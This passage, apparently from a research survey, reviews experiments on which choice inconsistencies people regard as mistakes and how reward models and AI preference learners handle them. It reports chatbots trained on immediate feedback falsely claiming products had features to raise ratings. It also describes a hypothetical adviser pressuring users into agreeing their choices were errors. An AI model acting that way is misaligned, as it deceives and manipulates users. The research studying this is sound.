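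The average is a poor guide to the user who chose A and D, because those choices violate the independence axiom. People who violated it were more likely to leave their choices in conflict than to correct them.

### Which violations people correct

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one axiom at a time. The original analysis had treated every conflict as separate evidence, although some people had as many as 22 opportunities to revise, and had given more weight to axioms with more questions. They corrected for this and compared how often people changed their gambles to fit each axiom and to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, and concluded that people see violations of these two axioms, but not of the other four, as mistakes.

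For some axioms, however, the comparison had little chance of finding a difference. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but so few had selected the opposite axiom that only seven conflicts were available for comparison. The results also depend on the gambles used. In two of the three transitivity questions, one option was clearly better on both average payoff and risk, so a violation was probably a lapse of attention that people could easily recognize.

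The evidence on independence is stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of their experiment online with 500 people, who changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of 471 conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% of 216 conflicts. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, presented arguments for the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, to people whose choices could affect their pay. Many of the 147 participants kept choices that violated the principle.

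Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the original finding, but the corresponding figure in the laboratory was 71%. Of the online participants, 51% selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them had not understood it or were not paying attention.

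Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people rarely correct violations of independence. They may reject the axiom, or they may not see that they have broken it, because it involves mixing gambles and is hard to understand. An adviser should leave the choice alone if the user rejects the axiom, and explain the conflict more clearly if the user hasn't grasped it. Revision rates can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of user leave their choices unchanged.

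### People who never wanted the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. Almost 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four axioms: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. They did not test independence.

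The researchers left out the opposite rules, since an axiom may look more attractive next to nonsense than alone. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". Their display showed what both gambles would pay for the same random number, so participants could see when they might regret a choice. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices relating to an axiom together, including those without a conflict. Selection rates were lower than in the original experiment, averaging 61% and ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Because the researchers made several changes at once, we can't tell from their results which one lowered the rates.

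Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who selected the axiom at the start, but Herweg and colleagues included everyone. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up not selecting the axiom and still violating it. When they excluded people who had not selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

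Both ways of counting can bias the result. If someone breaks transitivity and then changes nothing in the final stage, Herweg and colleagues would count the violation as unclear if the person had selected the rule and as intentional if they had not, even if they were just tired. The person had changed their mind about the rule in only 29% of the intentional cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite problem, because it excludes the people most likely to reject an axiom. The 70% is therefore not a general rate of intentional violation, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% is not a general rate of error.

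The display mattered less, except for dominance. One pair of gambles had these odds:

| | €30 | €9 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Worse gamble | 20% | 38% | 42% |

In the main experiment, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which listed only prizes and chances, and none of them did. The main experiment's display also showed that for some random numbers, the better gamble would pay nothing and the worse one €30. People may have picked the worse gamble deliberately, to avoid regretting such an outcome, or by mistake, because the fuller display made it hard to see which gamble was better.

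### Breaking the axiom into smaller steps

If independence is hard to grasp, people might judge it better in parts. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) divided it into six simpler axioms and asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They wanted a better measure of risk attitudes, since a financial adviser who relies on a client's first answers may build the client's errors into the plan.

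The students chose between safe and risky investments at age 35 and, if they took the risky one, again at 50. They saw the same choices in several forms. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another showed the combined chance of 25%. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26% initially chose differently on these two kinds of screen.

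The researchers then showed each student pairs of their own choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. The students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs. As a check, the researchers asked the same question about consistent pairs, and the students revised 1.9% of those. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and violations of transitivity from 38.1% to 5.3%.

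The students did not come to accept one of the six axioms, which requires people to choose the same way whether they see a decision alone or next to events that could have happened but didn't. Inconsistencies of this kind did not decline over either session. Independence depends on all six axioms, so someone could accept the other five and still have a principled reason to reject independence, perhaps because what might have happened affects how they feel about what did. The user with the four gambles would have such a reason if they expected to regret turning down the certain $3,000.

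Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how the revisions changed measured risk attitudes. The variance of the apparently random errors fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in average caution, though those estimates were imprecise. An adviser who used the revised answers would therefore have a less noisy picture of each client, and clients would look no bolder or more cautious on average.

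### Understanding the options and still choosing badly

A person's verdict on a choice deserves less weight if they misunderstood the options. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such misunderstanding from failing to optimize, which means understanding the options but not picking the one that best serves one's own aims. It calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, because a shortcut can save enough effort to justify a slightly worse result. Bernheim's earlier definition of a mistake required a misunderstanding, so it left out pure failures to optimize.

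The researchers tested 999 people on pairs of gambles similar to those in the running example. In one question, participants might choose between a certain $25 and an 80% chance of $30. The matching question offered the same amounts at a fifth of the chances, so participants chose between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. Preferring the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second matches the pattern of choosing A and D.

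Before each choice, most participants filled in a table of the possible prizes and their chances. When the tables were correct, people took the safer option 15 percentage points more often in questions with a certain payment than in matching questions without one. When the tables contained errors, the gap was 8 points. Misunderstanding the prizes or the odds therefore doesn't explain the pattern, so an adviser who assumed the user had misread the gambles would probably be wrong.

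The user may still have failed to optimize, which is harder to detect. To estimate how much of this their tables failed to detect, Bernheim and colleagues added tasks without risk. For example, every ticket in one bag might pay $25 and every ticket in the other 0.8 × $30, or $24. People chose the smaller amount in 11% of these tasks, and about a quarter of those errors came after they had filled in the tables correctly. Some may have doubted their arithmetic and picked the amount that needed no calculation.

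Among participants who filled in the tables only after making all their choices, those who made errors in the riskless tasks produced a version of the A-and-D pattern. The similarity to choices under real risk shrank sharply among people who understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, so much of it came from confusion about those tasks. This weakens the view of some economists that such similarities are a sign that the pattern is also an error when there is real risk.

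Confidence ratings don't solve the problem either. In the same group, the A-and-D pattern was stronger in choices that people rated at least 50 out of 100 for confidence, and it reversed in choices they rated lower. If low confidence were a sign of error, the people who did not show the pattern would be making the mistakes. In a follow-up with 600 people, many gave other reasons for low confidence, such as the chance that the gamble would lose or a near tie between the options. These results are another reason for caution about Conlon and Schwardmann's use of certainty to measure the quality of decisions after a chat.

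### When a revision is weak evidence

People can revise a choice for reasons other than recognizing a mistake. The online result for independence and its opposite shows that some people will change their gambles to fit a rule that makes no sense, once they have selected it. Those who selected the opposite rule tended to score lower on questions about the instructions, so they may not be typical. But a system that recorded only the change could not distinguish their revisions from corrected mistakes.

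Better reasoning did not reliably lead people toward the independence axiom either. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants ten questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Among people whose gambles conflicted with the axiom, 36% of those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit it and 17% dropped the axiom. Of those with above-average scores, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the axiom. The low scorers may have been right to distrust their first choices, or they may have deferred more readily to a rule the experimenter had shown them.

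Leaving a choice unchanged is also ambiguous. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 65% at their last. This increase is more likely due to fatigue than to a loss of respect for the axioms. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet people left 49% of their violations of it unchanged after reading an explanation. A dominated gamble offers a worse chance of winning and no compensating advantage, so many of these violations were probably errors that people failed to recognize, and an adviser would miss them by treating every unchanged choice as a considered judgment.

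People may also like a rule without wanting it to decide a particular case. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants selected rules about colored circles without seeing the gambles the rules would apply to. Someone might approve of independence in that form and then find that following it means giving up a guaranteed $3,000 that they need for rent. If they keep their choice of the $3,000, that could mean the rule has exceptions they couldn't have foreseen from the circles. Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that people may sometimes make an exception to a rule without having to abandon either the rule or the choice.

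Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of explaining axioms creates some pressure to agree. Their 1.9% revision rate for consistent pairs shows that people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. But the screens for those pairs didn't point out a conflict, so the rate doesn't measure how much pressure people felt when a screen did point one out.

### An endorsement the adviser produced

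A persuasive AI adviser could create much more pressure than a fixed screen. Suppose it tells the user that D conflicts with A, and the user replies that certainty matters to them. The adviser offers one analogy after another until the user agrees that D was a mistake, then records that the user has confirmed its judgment. The user may be sincere, but the agreement is poor evidence that the adviser was right, because the adviser might have talked the same user into defending both choices. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, a few minutes with a chatbot shifted participants' leanings. Sunstein's test of whether people are better off "as judged by themselves" is open to the same objection.

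Persuasion isn't always a problem. A user who hadn't noticed that C is a one-in-four chance of A learns something true when the adviser points it out, and may have a good reason to reconsider. But it is hard to tell how much of a user's change of mind comes from what they learned and how much from the adviser's skill in arguing.

Developers could measure this by randomly assigning users to hear the adviser's best case either for making the choices match or for treating a guaranteed payment differently. Suppose 60% of the first group called one of their choices a mistake, compared with 20% of the second. The 40-point difference would come from the adviser's choice of argument, so reporting the 60% as what users themselves believe would be misleading. If the two figures were close, the users' verdict would deserve more trust.

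### Asking the user who chose A and D

An adviser can reduce the pressure by asking for the user's view before giving its own. It should first check that the user understands the four prizes and chances, as Bernheim and colleagues did with their tables. Then it can show the two choices side by side without calling them inconsistent or mistaken.

The explanation needs a reason on each side. The adviser can point out that C is a one-in-four chance of getting A, and D is a one-in-four chance of getting B, which is a reason to pair A with C or B with D. Because this description alone is an argument for independence, the adviser should add that only A guarantees the money, which someone might give as a reason for choosing A and D. It can then ask whether that difference justifies the two choices or whether the user would like to change anything. Benjamin and colleagues offered participants answers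 that included indifference, confusion and having tried to please the experimenters, and an adviser could do the same.

| The user's answer | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The choices should match, and I prefer B to A | The user regards A as the mistake |
| The choices should match, and I prefer C to D | The user regards D as the mistake |
| The choices should differ, because A is guaranteed | The user sees no mistake and rejects independence in this case |
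| The options are about equally good to me | The conflict may reflect a near tie, so neither choice reveals much |
| I want to change both choices | B and C also break independence, so the user may be confused or close to indifferent |
| I don't know, or I'd rather leave it | The user has given no verdict |
| I said what I thought you wanted | The answer reflects pressure, and the adviser should disregard it |

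Only the first two answers would support a flag, each for a different choice. A user who prefers to keep A because it is guaranteed has already considered the inconsistency, so pointing it out again adds nothing. A user who doesn't know can still choose, and the adviser has no reason to record the choice as an error.

The developer can check the question by putting it to users who chose A and C, which already match. If many of them also change their choices, the wording is probably pushing people to revise. The developer could also ask some users again a few weeks later, in a new conversation with no reminder of their earlier answers. A user who still calls D a mistake gives better evidence than one who agreed at the end of a long chat.

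These experiments mostly showed people conflicts between their choices, not forecasts of how the choices would turn out. An adviser to the user who is thinking of leaving a secure job would have to show the predicted savings from staying and from leaving, and how uncertain those predictions are. The user might call leaving a mistake, explain that savings aren't their reason for wanting to leave, or reply that their employer is about to close. In the last case, the user would be correcting the adviser's forecast rather than their own choice.

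## How preference learners and reward models decide which choices are errors

Preference learners and reward models seldom have data on which choices people consider mistakes, so they need a rule for distinguishing what people want from their errors. Designers usually choose this rule before they collect any data, and the most common one includes the coherence benchmark.

### One score for each output

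Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a positive strength $s$, and the chance that an annotator prefers X to Y is X's share of their combined strength:

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{s_X}{s_X + s_Y}$$

If X has a strength of 3 and Y a strength of 1, annotators should prefer X 75% of the time. A neural network can produce any number, including negative ones, so designers have it produce a score $r$ and set $s = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_X}$ gives

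$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' marks as probable as possible under this formula.

The same formula says that the log odds of X over Y equal the gap in scores:

$$\ln \frac{P(X \succ Y)}{1 - P(X \succ Y)} = r_X - r_Y$$

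The gaps between scores add, so the odds multiply. If annotators prefer X to Y 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer Y to Z 60% of the time, the odds of X over Z must be 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% preference for X. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, a model of this kind can't represent a cycle, because the output with the higher score is always the favorite. A designer who uses one therefore assumes transitivity before collecting any annotations.

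### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same prompt, 100 times for each pair. X beats Y 60 times, Y beats Z 60 times, and Z beats X 60 times. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 60 against one answer and 40 against the other. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their total wins, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

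Log loss measures how far such predictions fall short. It is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so lower is better. The Bradley-Terry fit and a model free to predict 60% for each winner compare as follows:

$$-\ln 0.5 = 0.693 \qquad\qquad -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

The difference of 0.020 reflects the whole pattern. It looks trivial because a 60% preference is hard to predict even with the right probabilities. Annotators who chose by coin toss would have produced the same three scores, so anyone who sees only the scores will mistake the cycle for noise.

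Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. In the cycle above, each step has log odds of 0.405 and the three add up to 1.216, so no scores can reproduce it exactly. Xing also shows that when preferences are mild, this misfit increases log loss by about one-eighth of the average squared log odds that the best scores leave unexplained. Here that comes to 0.021, close to the true figure.

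The fit can go wrong even when the majority preferences are transitive. In an example adapted from Xing, annotators compare each pair of answers 100 times.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

A beats both B and C. But B has more total wins than A (128 to 120), so B gets the highest score, and a model trained on these scores would learn to produce B. Xing attributes this to annotators noticing some differences more easily than others. In the example, A is the best answer and C the worst, but C's faults are easy to notice when it is compared with B and hard to notice when it is compared with A.

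When annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that most annotators had no time to find. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two answers equal scores in either case, and the choices of the few annotators who found the flaw count as noise.

Xing found a slight cyclic pattern in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed a Bradley-Terry model. Chance alone would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

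A single score also loses little information when it is used to rank whole language models. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise, compared with 0.029 bits for the cycle of X, Y and Z. The votes pool many prompts and voters, so they don't show how often cycles arise among answers to one prompt, or whether any one voter's preferences form a cycle.

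### Cycles without an inconsistent annotator

A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose 100 annotators rank X, Y and Z like this:

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 40 |
| Y, Z, X | 20 |
| Z, X, Y | 20 |
| Z, Y, X | 20 |

X beats Y by 60 to 40, Y beats Z by 60 to 40, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. These are the same figures as before, but here each of the 100 annotators has transitive preferences. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No annotator's choices violate the coherence benchmark, and the contradiction appears only when a developer pools them. A developer who gave less weight to the choices that didn't fit would be treating disagreement between people as error.

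The developer may not be able to tell from paired comparisons which situation they are in. If each annotator judges a single pair, 100 people with firm but different rankings produce the same data as 100 people who each waver between the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden groups of annotators, and that developers need rankings of three or more. It also notes that one person can have cyclic preferences when different attributes decide different comparisons, as with the car buyer who weighed safety in some pairs and price in another.

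*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a set of scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds for any method that gives each output a single score, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another such method would not help. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. Under a common model of how rankings vary between people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

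That model limits how much better one answer can be than another, and one cycle anywhere among thousands of answers satisfies the theorem. The result shows that perfect agreement with majorities is usually impossible, but not how often a cycle affects the answers users would get.

### Models that allow cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes the General Preference Model, which gives each output a list of numbers instead of a single score. The model calculates a result for each pair of outputs from their two lists, and swapping the outputs reverses the result's sign. These preferences can form a cycle. For example, if X, Y and Z are arrows of equal length, placed clockwise in that order a third of a turn apart, and each arrow beats any that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

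A model like this can predict 60% for every pair in the cycle, but it measures only how X does against a given alternative, not how good X is on its own. Developers then need another way to decide what a language model should learn to produce. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models are each trained to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. With X, Y and Z, both models end up giving each answer a third of the time. Any answer then wins half its comparisons on average, so neither model can win more often by changing how often it gives each answer.

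The trained model gives the same answer every time only if that answer beats every other by a majority. Liu, Long and colleagues show that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. They see this as an advantage because varied answers preserve minority preferences, whereas a language model trained heavily to maximize a single score tends to give one answer every time. Variety is useful when a user asks which novel to read, but less welcome when a user asks three times whether to take a start-up job and gets different advice each time.

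Allowing cycles also doesn't determine which choices are errors. If Z beat X only because some annotators misread the instructions, a Bradley-Terry fit would remove the mistake along with any real cyclic preference, while a model that allows cycles would learn both.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Many preference learners observe actions instead of paired comparisons, and inferring goals from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach assumes noisy rationality, which gives each option $a$ the probability

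$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

where $V(a)$ is the option's value to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose better options. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Under it, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and all mistakes are random.

This assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose the shopper who paid for express delivery on gifts ordered a month early values standard delivery one unit more than express, but never notices that the website ticks the express box in advance. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a 27% chance of an express order if the shopper prefers standard by one unit, and a 73% chance if the shopper prefers express by one unit. The system would treat one express order as noise, but after 12 in a row, it rates a preference for express as about 163,000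 times as likely as the shopper's true preference for standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't determine which choices are errors. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. Quite different pairs of reward function and planner lead to the same choices.

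| What the shopper wants | How the shopper chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Always takes the best option | Express |
| To avoid speed | Always takes the worst option | Express |
| Nothing in particular | Takes express whatever the goal | Express |
| To save money | Overlooks boxes ticked in advance | Express |

An experiment doesn't settle which description is right. Suppose the website leaves the box empty and the shopper takes standard delivery. We can still keep the first description by saying that the shopper wants express when the box is ticked and standard when it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows in advance what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any goal fits the behavior once the planner is adjusted to match. Whatever the system does for the person, its loss would be at least half the maximum possible under some goal that fits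 the behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The first three descriptions are little longer than a record of the behavior. The fourth has to specify which boxes the shopper overlooks, how often and why. Even if the system found the fourth, reversing both its goal and its planner would fit the behavior equally well and add only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the fourth description is longer.

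The coherence benchmark can't determine whether a person's choices serve their goals, because a shopper who always takes the worst option for their goals is as consistent as one who always takes the best.

People face a similar difficulty when they try to infer an AI agent's preferences from its recommendations. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) shows that if the agent may misread the list of options, several rankings can fit the same recommendations. The paper again addresses this with an extra assumption, that the agent's version of one list is contained in its version of another exactly when the first real list is contained in the second.

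### What each way out assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. To do so, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior. A system needs some too, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Researchers have tried several.

| Approach | What it assumes | Where it can fail |
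|---|---|---|
| Treat errors as noise | Errors are random, and costly ones are rarer | The shopper repeats one mistake |
| Model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning | The designer has listed the right biases | The shopper's oversight isn't on the list |
| Learn how people err from tasks with known goals | People err in the same way elsewhere | Someone is careful in a test and careless at a checkout |
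| Treat biases as good use of limited thinking | Human goals roughly match those that evolution favored | People want many things that evolution didn't favor |
| Ask people which choices were mistakes | Their verdicts are stable and their own | The wording or order of the questions changes the verdict |
| Record how long people take | Slowness means the same thing in every comparison | An annotator was distracted |

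Modeling particular biases helps most when the designer already knows what is going wrong. A system that considers the possibility that the shopper overlooked a box could recover the shopper's wish to save money, because the orders would change when the box was empty. Horter and colleagues' method of giving suspect comparisons less weight also falls into this category, since it depends on a list of biases.

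Response times are attractive because annotation software can record them without extra effort from the annotator. Xing tested their value on 31,854 judgements by 25 people, who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was each time. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference. The response time carried far more, 0.035 bits, but still too little to interpret any one judgement. The bars had no hidden flaws, so the data don't show how long annotators take when they miss one.

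### Learning from choices or from instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people from their choices or from their descriptions of what they want. They had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of gambles and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices, and another received the prompt. Each then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

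| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Choices had a modest but statistically clear advantage over prompts. Two past choices were enough to match the written prompt if they came from the harder questions. A prompt written by Claude did nearly as well as the choices, so people's main difficulty seems to be putting their preferences into words.

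The last row of the table supports building in coherence. An expected utility model can't represent the user who chose A and D, so it gets one of the two choices wrong. But with only 13 choices to learn from, it predicted people's choices as accurately on average as an agent with no such restriction, even though it treated violations of independence as noise.

The gap between the two agents varied from person to person. Ellis and Huang counted each participant's preference reversals between matching gambles, known as Allais-type patterns after the economist Maurice Allais. A quarter of participants showed none of these patterns, and for them the two agents did about equally well on the set of questions that used the same chances of winning as the four gambles. With each additional pattern, out of a possible four, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the prompt and 2.6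 points for the agent given the choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger among people with all four patterns than among people with none. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which they can act on more easily than describe.

The accuracy figures don't show whether an agent has learned what someone wants. If a participant misread a gamble in the first round and would misread a similar one in the second, an agent is marked correct for predicting the error. An agent acting for that participant would repeat the error with real money.

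Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of participants had chosen to rely on the better one, which is not reliably different from guessing.

When a user's past choices and written prompt point to different gambles, an agent given both has to decide whether to treat the choices as errors. Claude followed the written prompt in 67% of these conflicts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. One agent could therefore treat a past choice as a mistake while another treats it as better evidence than the prompt, and the user would have no way of knowing which.

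### Expecting people to be too rational

No one can check a real person's inferred preferences against their true ones, so in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) simulated people and set their preferences in advance. Each simulated person split budgets much as participants did in Choi and colleagues' two-account task. A language model saw up to 125 of one simulated person's decisions and then recommended how that person should divide 25 new budgets.

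The simulated people differed in risk aversion (the ordinary caution that expected utility theory allows) and disappointment aversion (giving extra weight to the worse result). Someone without disappointment aversion weights two equally likely results at 50% each, but someone with the highest level in the study gives the worse result a weight of 66%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 learned risk aversion much better than disappointment aversion. For a typical simulated person, its recommendations were within about 5% of the ideal split after it had seen five past decisions, and seeing 120 more did not improve them. However many decisions GPT-5 had seen, its recommendations implied no disappointment aversion. A person without disappointment aversion obeys expected utility theory, so the recommendations had the same effect as a built-in coherence benchmark, although the prompts did not include one.

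Anthropic's Claude recovered both traits across most of the range, and three standard machine-learning methods improved consistently as they received more decisions, so this isn't a limit of the data or of language models in general. Google's Gemini did best with people who strongly disliked disappointment. But Kim and colleagues' simulated people never made mistakes, so the test shows whether a system can learn unusual preferences but not whether it can distinguish them from errors.

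Language models may also overestimate how rationally people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models predicted which gamble people would choose in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When asked what monkeys would do, GPT-4o gave less rational predictions that were closer to the human choices.

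These models date from 2024, and later ones may predict people's choices more accurately. Average payoff is also a stricter standard than expected utility, so part of the gap reflects ordinary caution about money. But a preference learner that assumed people maximize their average payoff would classify the user's choice of A over B as an error.

Liu, Geng and colleagues also had models infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, and both GPT-4o and the observers came close to assuming that the chooser was rational. A system that makes this assumption is likely to fail by missing errors. If it treats every choice as deliberate, it would infer from a box the shopper never saw that the shopper likes fast delivery.

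### Feedback after the result

Developers can instead apply the outcome benchmark by collecting feedback after people know how a decision turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a user who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and that the chatbot's own words influence this guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes.

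The main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to rely on the chatbot for information about three products. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest was $800 scores 0.8. During training on immediate feedback, simulated customers' satisfaction rose but this score fell. Some of the trained chatbots falsely said that a product had the feature.

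Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens after the conversation and show the evaluator the result before asking for feedback. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. As long as it runs separately from the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the customer's expectations. The researchers tested both versions on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
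|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings customers gave before they learned what they had bought hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. A consistency check wouldn't have helped, because if every customer prefers the chatbot that promises 8K resolution, their comparisons contain no cycle and a Bradley-Terry model fits them well. The customers all make the same mistake, and they discover it only when they learn what they bought.

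The setting favored hindsight. The researchers told participants what to look for, so everyone agreed on the measure, and it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Participants weren't spending their own money, and a language model stood in for the evaluators during training. For the user considering a start-up job, a simulation would need the same forecasts that are hard to make for the outcome benchmark.

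Hindsight also changes only the feedback used in training. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots in the human study with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model but, as Xing notes, keeps the Bradley-Terry link between choices and scores. The method therefore still assumes that preferences are transitive, even though the feedback now reflects results.

Luck also makes errors harder to identify. Whether a television has the feature doesn't depend on luck, but a good gamble can lose, and people who know that it lost tend to rate the decision harshly, as in the surgery experiment. Averaging over many evaluators doesn't fully solve this, because a paired comparison records which result was better but not by how much.

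Suppose evaluators compare advice to take A with advice to take B, and see one simulated result for each. B pays $4,000 in 80% of simulations, so it wins 80% of the comparisons and gets a higher score than A. If B's prize were cut to $3,010, B would be worth only $2,408 on average, but it would still beat A's $3,000 in 80% of simulations and lead by the same margin. Developers could avoid this by showing evaluators every possible result of each gamble and its probability. But the evaluators would then face the same choice as the original user, and the developer would again have to decide whether their answers were mistakes.

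## Who is wrongly corrected under each benchmark

A developer who applies either benchmark will flag some sound choices and miss some real mistakes. The benchmarks differ in how often these errors occur and whose choices they involve.

### False flags on people who meant it

Herweg and colleagues provide the best figures for the coherence benchmark, because they let everyone revise. They compared 237 people with four axioms, which makes 948 checks of one person against one axiom. Per 1,000 checks, the results come to:

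| Result of the check | Number |
|---|---|
| No violation, before or after revision | 592 |
| Clear violation, intentional | 176 |
| Clear violation, mistaken | 77 |
| Unclear | 155 |

If a system flagged only the 253 clear violations, about seven in ten flags would be false by the chooser's own verdict. But a violation becomes clear only through what the person does afterwards, so a real system would flag every initial violation, about 401 per 1,000 checks. Of those flags, 44% would be false if all the unclear violations were mistakes, and 81% if none were.

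Asking people first whether they want to follow the rule helps considerably. The table gives the share of clear violations that were intentional.

| Axiom | Everyone | People who had selected the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes, partly because they followed up only people who had selected a rule. A developer who wants few false flags could flag only violations of dominance, and only for users who say they accept it. The system would then miss people who first reject dominance but would later call their violation a mistake.

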